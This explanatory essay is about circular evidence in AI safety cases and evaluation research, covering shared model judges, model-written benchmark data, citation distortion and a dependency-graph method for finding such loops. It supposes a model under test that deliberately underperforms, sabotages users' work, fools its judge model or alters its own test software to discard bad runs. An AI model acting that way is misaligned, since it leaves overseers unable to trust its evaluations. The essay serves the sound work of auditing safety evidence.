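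A language model can read the reports themselves, so it might detect a loop that a logic program would miss. Yu and colleagues had four models review safety cases and similar documents. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best, but the models' reviews sometimes contained fabricated claims or comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that human reviewers are still needed. Using a model as a reviewer also adds another dependency. If the company asked M1 to review M2's safety case, M1 would be assessing evidence it had helped produce.

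### Tracing the evidence

To find loops that the diagram leaves out, a reviewer can take these steps:

1. For each item of evidence, list the models, data and people that produced it, and then whatever shaped those sources.
2. Mark every source whose reliability the safety case itself has to establish.
3. Suppose the safety claim is false, and ask whether the evidence would look the same.
4. Count the independent items again, grouping those that could be wrong for the same reason.

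Suppose the first step shows that M2 repaired the software for test 2, much as Opus 4.6 debugged its own evaluations, and that M1 wrote some of M2's training data. The list might then look like this:

| Source | Part in the evidence | Must the safety case establish its reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | Repaired the software for test 2 | Yes, because it is the model under test |
| M1 | Scored all three tests | Yes, because M2 may have learned its blind spots |
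| Human ratings | Validated M1's scores for older models | No, but they don't cover M2 |
| Engineers | Wrote the scenarios for all three tests | No, but they may have overlooked the same danger in each |

Every source depends on others, so the tracing could go on forever. It can reasonably stop at a source that could barely affect the result, like the mercury thermometer in Regnault's apparatus, or at one that separate evidence shows to be reliable.

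The claim determines what to mark in the second step. A safety case claiming that M2 lacks the skill to sabotage anything depends on M2's honesty if M2 could deliberately do badly on the tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses the conservative approach of Balesni and colleagues, who assume that the AI is misaligned and don't use its alignment to argue that it is safe. A cautious reviewer can assume the same of M2, and then can't trust its repairs to test 2 until someone else has checked them.

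For the third step, the reviewer supposes that M2 does sabotage its users' work. Test 2 could still show no sabotage if M2's repairs made the software discard the runs that went badly. All three tests could show none if M1 can't recognise it. Finding no sabotage is good evidence only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Greenwell and colleagues similarly classify an argument from a lack of counter-evidence as a fallacy unless someone has searched thoroughly enough for that evidence.

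People who built a system may struggle to imagine that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team could write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. A countercase needs only one strong objection to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the people challenging the safety case come from outside the company.

The fourth step matters most when an argument relies on several safeguards or tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for arguing that several independent safeguards protect against harm, with human review as a second barrier in case automatic content filters fail. But if the reviewers see only what the filters flag, they can't catch what the filters miss, so the system has only one barrier against that content.

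### Three tests with one judge

A calculation shows how much recounting can change the conclusion. Suppose a safe model passes each of the three sabotage tests independently with probability 0.95. An unsafe model fools M1 on all three tests with probability 0.2. Otherwise, it passes each test with probability 0.1.

On any single test, an unsafe model therefore passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. If M2 passes all three, an evaluator who treats the tests as independent will calculate

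0.95³ / 0.28³ = 0.857 / 0.022 ≈ 39

and conclude that the results favour safety by 39 to 1. But a model that has fooled M1 once is likely to fool it again. The correct calculation is

0.95³ / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³) = 0.857 / 0.201 ≈ 4.3

so the three passes favour safety by only about 4 to 1. If the company had thought there was a 10% chance that M2 was unsafe, the first calculation would reduce that to 0.3% and the second to 2.5%.

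A single pass already favours safety by 3.4 to 1, and the other two tests add little. The third pass slightly lowers the odds of safety, from 4.34 to 4.27, because most of the unsafe models that pass the first two tests are ones that fool M1. Those models never fail, whereas a safe model sometimes does.

The company wouldn't know the true probability that an unsafe model fools M1, but it can try different values:

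| Chance of fooling M1 on all three tests | Odds of safety, tests treated as independent | Odds of safety, allowing for the shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 857 to 1 | 857 to 1 |
| 1% | 662 to 1 | 78 to 1 |
| 5% | 281 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 20% | 39 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 5.2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

These odds measure only the strength of the test results and don't account for how likely M2 was to be safe before testing. Even a 1% chance of fooling M1 makes the evidence more than eight times weaker than it appears. Running more tests with the same judge can't fix this. If the chance of fooling M1 is 20%, the odds can't exceed 5 to 1, however many tests M2 passes.

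Changing the judge for one test would help more. If people scored the third test, and an unsafe model passed it just as often but for unrelated reasons, three passes would favour safety by about 15 to 1. The company could also test M1 on deliberately unsafe models, as Anthropic did with its auditing process. If M1 caught 59 out of 59, the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such models.

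Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as low, medium and high to exact probabilities, but they find it enlightening to try a range of numbers. They cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, which found that all 12 of the proposals it examined for calculating confidence in safety cases could produce implausible results. The table is therefore more useful for seeing how much a shared judge matters than for deciding whether M2 is safe.

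Shared sources do less damage when an argument needs several different claims to be true. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in all seven together, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Multiplying assumes that the components are independent, but adding up the doubts avoids this assumption. Seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%, and the total doubt can't exceed this however the components are related.

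The individual figures still have to be right, and a single source could have made all seven too high. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of experts to estimate probabilities for a safety case, and they say this makes the estimates reproducible. A company that did this for M2 would need to add those models to its list of sources. If the models were related to M2, they might give the same overconfident estimate every time.

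### Checks that fail without warning

A safety case may also cite an audit showing that its tests are valid, and the audit can be wrong too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe what went wrong with one of their own. They were using a type of audit that edits a benchmark's questions and watches the score. Changing the format or wording should make little difference, while changing what the question tests should often make a large one. They applied this to five safety benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and found several faults in their software that the reported numbers would have hidden:

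| What the numbers seemed to show | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Relabelling the answer options had no effect | The new labels never reached the model |
| Mistral scored 99% on a test of stereotyping | The software counted the stereotyped sentence as correct |
| Qwen got a perfect score on a test of truthfulness | The correct answers always came first |
| Changes of format and wording had no effect on a toxicity test | The software looked for the answers among the model's 50 likeliest next words, usually didn't find them, and used a default |

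Li and colleagues introduced the last fault while repairing the first, and noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores. M2's repairs to test 2 carry the same risk even if M2 is honest, because an accidental mistake can also make a test miss the problem it is meant to detect.

Some results were ambiguous even when the software worked. Changing the demographic group in questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, had no effect on Qwen's score. A fair model should give this result, but so might a model that can't do the task. Qwen got only 34% of the questions right, about what guessing would give with three options.

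The study is small, with 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that such faults occur but not how common they are. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark counted as confirmatory, the highest of the researchers' categories. The study's design ruled this out, because a confirmatory result had to pass six checks, and Li and colleagues had proposed two of them but not carried them out. The lack of confirmatory results therefore isn't evidence against the benchmarks.

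They recommend that auditors publish a log of every fault, including how they found it, what the wrong result looked like, whether a repair had introduced it and how much fixing it changed the main result. They also recommend adding an automatic test to catch the same fault if it returns. For M2, a reviewer could use such a log to see which repairs had changed the results of test 2.

Another way to check an audit is to plant faults and see whether it finds them. Li and colleagues point out that this works only for faults someone has already thought of. Testing M1 on deliberately unsafe models has the same limitation.

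## How to find circular support across a research literature

Circular support is harder to find in a research literature than in a safety case, because a literature has no boundaries within which a patient reviewer could trace everything. Each paper may look sound even when the field's trust in a judge or dataset comes from papers that all depend on one another. Researchers in other sciences have faced this problem, and AI researchers can borrow from their methods.

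### A claim that grew by citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, connected by 675 citations, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

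Only ten of the papers at the centre of the analysis had original data that bore on the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

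Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. By 2007, there were 220,553 paths supporting the claim, and 95% of them ran through four review articles by the same research group. The number of paths shows how far a claim has spread rather than how much evidence supports it. If 50 papers cite a review that cites four experiments, that makes 200 paths but still only four experiments.

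Some citations also changed what the cited paper had claimed. One paper stated as fact that the amyloid deposits come before other damage to the fibres, and cited a paper that had only suggested it. Of 37 citations for this point, nine were to papers that didn't mention the order of events.

None of this proves the claim is false. Greenberg simulated a network in which papers that cited the supportive data also cited the critical data, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. The literature would have looked divided instead of settled.

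A program can do part of this work once someone has classified the citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about irrigation, food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It calculated how many citation paths ended in a document that gave no source or didn't make the claim.

### Counting circular analyses

Greenberg's network had shared sources but no obvious loop. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) looked for a problem closer to circular evaluation. A brain scan measures activity at roughly 100,000 points, and researchers often select the points that respond to an experiment and analyse only those. If they use the same data for both steps, the noise that helped a point get selected also inflates the final result.

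The team read all 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found this mistake in 57 of them, or 42%. Another 20 gave too little information to tell, so the true share was between 42% and 57%.

To show how much damage the mistake can do, Kriegeskorte and colleagues tried to work out from brain activity what kind of object a person was looking at and which of two tasks the person was doing. The circular analysis got both right more than 90% of the time, and it did equally well on random numbers. When they used separate data to select the points, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, or chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object stayed at about 75%, so one of the two findings was real. This is why they don't conclude that all 57 papers were wrong. We couldn't treat every paper in a similar count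 of circular AI papers as wrong either.

### Loops in genetics

The closest parallel to AI benchmarks is in genetics, where researchers also rank competing tools, in this case ones that predict whether a missense variant (a mutation that changes one building block of a protein) causes disease. *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants* (Grimm, Azencott and colleagues, 2015) compares ten tools on five datasets and describes two types of circularity. In type 1, the same variants appear in a tool's training data and in the test. In type 2, the variants are different but come from the same proteins.

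Type 2 is easier to miss. If a database lists mostly harmful variants for one protein and mostly harmless ones for another, a tool can score well by learning which protein each variant belongs to, without learning anything about individual mutations. Grimm and colleagues found that evaluators who ignore both types of circularity may rank the affected tools first, even ahead of methods that combine several tools.

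*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* tested the effect of type 1 circularity on seven tools. All seven did notably better when the test included variants from their training data, and their ranking changed. In AI research, type 1 is called contamination. Type 2 resembles a benchmark whose new questions come from the same templates as the old ones.

Removing the overlap doesn't solve everything, because the tools may also have influenced the answer key:

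```
prediction tool  →  clinical label  →  prediction tool
```

Specialists can use the tools' predictions when they classify a variant as harmful. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* explains that guidelines from 2015 treated such predictions mainly as supporting evidence, but newer recommendations give some tools more weight. Recent labels may therefore favour the tools that helped to produce them, even if no test variant was in the training data.

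### Why citations hide the loop

A program that searched a citation network for loops would rarely find one, because papers cite earlier papers. The exceptions are mostly papers whose authors exchanged drafts. A citation also doesn't show how a paper used the earlier work, since authors cite a dataset they trained on in the same way as a competing method they outperformed.

Loops appear when we replace the papers with the artefacts they share, such as models, datasets, metrics and judges. A paper is finished once it comes out, but its dataset stays in use, and a later paper can offer new reasons to trust it. If those reasons depend on something that researchers built with the dataset, the loop closes. The method has five steps:

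1. For each paper, record who or what generated, filtered, labelled, judged or validated each artefact. Include the exact version and the sentence that supports the entry.
2. Turn the records into a dependency graph, with a node for every artefact and every set of human judgments.
3. Find the strongly connected components. These are groups of nodes in which the arrows lead from any node to any other. A component with at least two nodes contains a loop, as does a single node with an arrow to itself.
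4. Where the literature counts two results as separate confirmations, list everything upstream of each and see what appears on both lists.
5. Check whether an independent anchor reaches each claim by a path that avoids the loops and shared sources.

Most of the effort goes into the first step. Standard algorithms can find the components even in a graph of 100,000 papers, because their running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows.

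### Five invented papers

Suppose a small literature consists of these papers, where H is a set of human ratings:

| Paper | What it reports | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | Model M-1 wrote the answers in training set D | M-1 → D |
| 2 (2024) | Judge J, trained on D, agrees with people about older models | D → J, H → J |
| 3 (2024) | J supplied the answer key for benchmark B | J → B |
| 4 (2025) | Model M-2, trained on D, does well on B, and J prefers its answers to a rival's | D → M-2, B → M-2, J → M-2 |
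| 5 (2026) | D is good training data, because models trained on it do well on B | B → D |

Each paper cites only earlier ones, so the citation network has no loop. The artefacts do:

```
D  →  J  →  B  →  D
```

If model M-1 often makes a certain mistake, its answers in dataset D will contain that mistake, and model J may learn it. If it does, J writes the mistake into the answer key for benchmark B, so models that learned the same mistake from D score well on B. Paper 5 takes their scores as evidence that D is good.

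Paper 4 presents M-2's score on B and J's preference for M-2's answers as two results. The fourth step shows that both depend on the same five items (B, J, D, M-1 and H), so the second result adds much less than it seems to. Because M-2 and J both learned from M-1's answers, preference leakage may also have raised both results.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. H leads to J, and through J to B, D and M-2, so a program that accepted any path from human judgments would pass every paper. But if we delete D, J and B from the graph, H no longer leads to anything. H still gives some reason to trust J, especially if M-2 resembles the older models that people rated. To support the claim about M-2 independently, researchers would need people to compare its answers with the rival's. For D, people could compare a model trained on D with one trained on other data.

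M-1 and M-2 have separate nodes here, and neither is part of the loop. If they belong to one family and M-2 has inherited M-1's faults, it makes sense to merge them. The merged node, M, has arrows to and from D, so the component grows to include M, D, J and B. It is best to record the versions separately and run the search with and without merging them, because a program can easily merge two versions but can't separate them if they were recorded as one node.

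The search will also flag harmless loops. Paper 5 trained trial models on D to test D's quality, which adds arrows from D to the trial models and back. This is the normal way to test a dataset, and the models could have done badly. The search could also flag nearly everything. So much text on the web now comes from language models that drawing an arrow for every trace of it might put most recent models in one component. Recording how much each source contributed would let a reviewer set aside minor sources.

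### What reviewers of AI research have counted

The main large literature reviews in AI count the parts of a circular dependency separately. An early example is a 2021 review by Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino, which covered 769 machine translation papers from the previous decade. They found that a growing number of papers relied only on differences in BLEU scores, with no human evaluation or significance test, although researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics as improvements on BLEU. When a field relies on one metric, its results share a source of evidence, even if no system was tuned to that metric.

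In the review by Bean and colleagues, about 139 of the 445 benchmarks included items written by language models and about 76 used a model as a judge. The researchers don't report how many did both, which could be anywhere from none to all 76. If the two choices were unrelated, the number would be about 24, and some of those benchmarks would have used different models for the two jobs. The counts are also uncertain, because when two reviewers independently classified 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

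*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language-model judges in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and examined 33 that covered several languages or languages with little data. Most relied on a single judge, and the review lists only one that combined the verdicts of several. It classified the papers by judging method, task, judge model, language coverage and how the judge was checked, but not by whether the judge was related to the model that produced the text.

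*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 medical studies. GPT models served as judges in 36 of them and were the only judges in 27. Only two studies tested whether the judge favoured its own output, and 13 involved no human experts. Li and colleagues warn that a judge and a system from the same family may miss the same medical errors, in which case high agreement could reflect "shared ignorance". Their main results don't show how many of the 49 studies used a judge from the same family as the system it assessed, though GPT's dominance makes it likely that some did.

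*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) says that it is increasingly common for the same model to write a text and score it, and that this can happen by accident when two teams choose the same model or similar prompts. The claim is plausible, but it needs a count like the one for brain imaging. A random sample of papers would be enough. If reviewers checked 300 papers and found that the judge was related to the data generator in 20% of them, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

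### Missing and unreliable records

Some arrows are impossible to draw because developers don't disclose their training data. Geneticists have the same problem. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* tried to check ten leading tools for type 1 circularity, but the developers of some tools couldn't publish the variants they had trained on, which came from a licensed database. For other tools, the researchers rebuilt the training data from published descriptions and couldn't be sure it matched the original.

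In AI, readers can't check claims like the one by Naser and colleagues that their question writer, judges and tested models share no training pipeline. Even the people who built a system may not know what it shares with its evaluator. Dietz and colleagues warn that a system can absorb parts of an evaluator's method through training data or shared rules of thumb, even when the teams behind the two work independently.

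A missing record doesn't show that there is no dependency, so the graph needs to mark these cases as "unknown". A reviewer can then search the graph twice, first without the unknown arrows and then with all of them. The two results give lower and upper limits on how much of the support is circular, like the 42% and 57% for brain imaging.

Vague model names cause a different problem. A paper that reports using "GPT-4o" could mean any of several versions, and a program may combine two models into one node or split one model into two. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) present a tool that finds benchmark questions matching a user's needs, and they identify the model behind it as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. The exact name lets a reader see that the same model rewrites the user's request, filters the questions and grades their relevance, which is a loop. Diddee and colleagues compared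 the grades with those from a small Gemini model, which were similar (correlation 0.795), and also had ten practitioners rate retrieved questions. The practitioners' ratings are the better check, since the two models may share errors.

Reading thousands of papers by hand is slow, so reviewers will want language models to extract the records. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, used detailed prompts to extract how many models served as judges, what instructions they received and whether the authors compared them with people. Small error rates matter more in a graph than in a count. If a model finds 90% of the true arrows and its misses are independent, it will find all three arrows of the loop in the invented papers only 73% of the time. False arrows can also create loops that don't exist.

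People can catch the false loops by checking the quoted sentence behind every arrow in them. To estimate how many real loops the model missed, they would have to read a random sample of papers in full. The extraction also adds a dependency, because a model might describe papers about its own family too favourably. Using a model from another company for part of the extraction would help to test this.

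### What papers should report

Authors could remove much of this work by reporting a few more facts. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. They cover the judge's family, version and access date, how the test set was created, and whether the judge's validity was checked. The answers would fill in many of the arrows, but none of the questions directly covers whether the judge, or a related model, also produced the data.

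Other proposals come closer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting websites cited by AI search engines, recommends that the generator and judge come from different model families and that every study keep one measure that needs no judge, such as clicks. Li and colleagues also recommend a judge from a different family, and define a family by its shared training data and training process. That definition is more useful than one based on product names, although outsiders often can't verify how a model was trained.

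*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, shows how to report how much people and models each contributed to a benchmark. It states that people revised 18.65% of the questions and 65.53% of the answers, and that GLM and DeepSeek revised the rest. Any bias from the models is therefore more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from the answer key.

The following items would supply most of the graph:

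| What authors would report | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Exact version and access date of every model | Separate nodes for separate versions |
| Who wrote, reworded, filtered and labelled the test items, with shares | Arrows into the benchmark, and their size |
| Which models' output the tested system learned from, or "unknown" | Arrows into the system |
| Which metrics or judges the developers used to tune or choose the system | Metric interference |
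| What the judge learned from, and which systems its meta-evaluation covered | Arrows into the judge, and the limits of its validation |
| Which judgments people made before seeing any model's answer | Independent anchors |

Authors could also publish these facts in a form that software can read. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* introduced a vocabulary for machine-readable citations in 2010, which lets programs combine the reference lists of many papers into a network. *Micropublications*, which builds on Greenberg's work, proposed linking each claim directly to the data and methods behind it. A similar vocabulary for AI would need links such as "generated by", "filtered by" and "judged by", each with a version number. Reviewers could then update the graph whenever a new paper appeared, without asking a language model to guess what the researchers had done.

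Companies will probably still refuse to publish their training data, but a smaller disclosure would help, such as whether they deliberately trained a model on a particular judge's output. They may not be able to rule out accidental exposure, since that output could have reached the model through the web, so they would sometimes have to answer "unknown".
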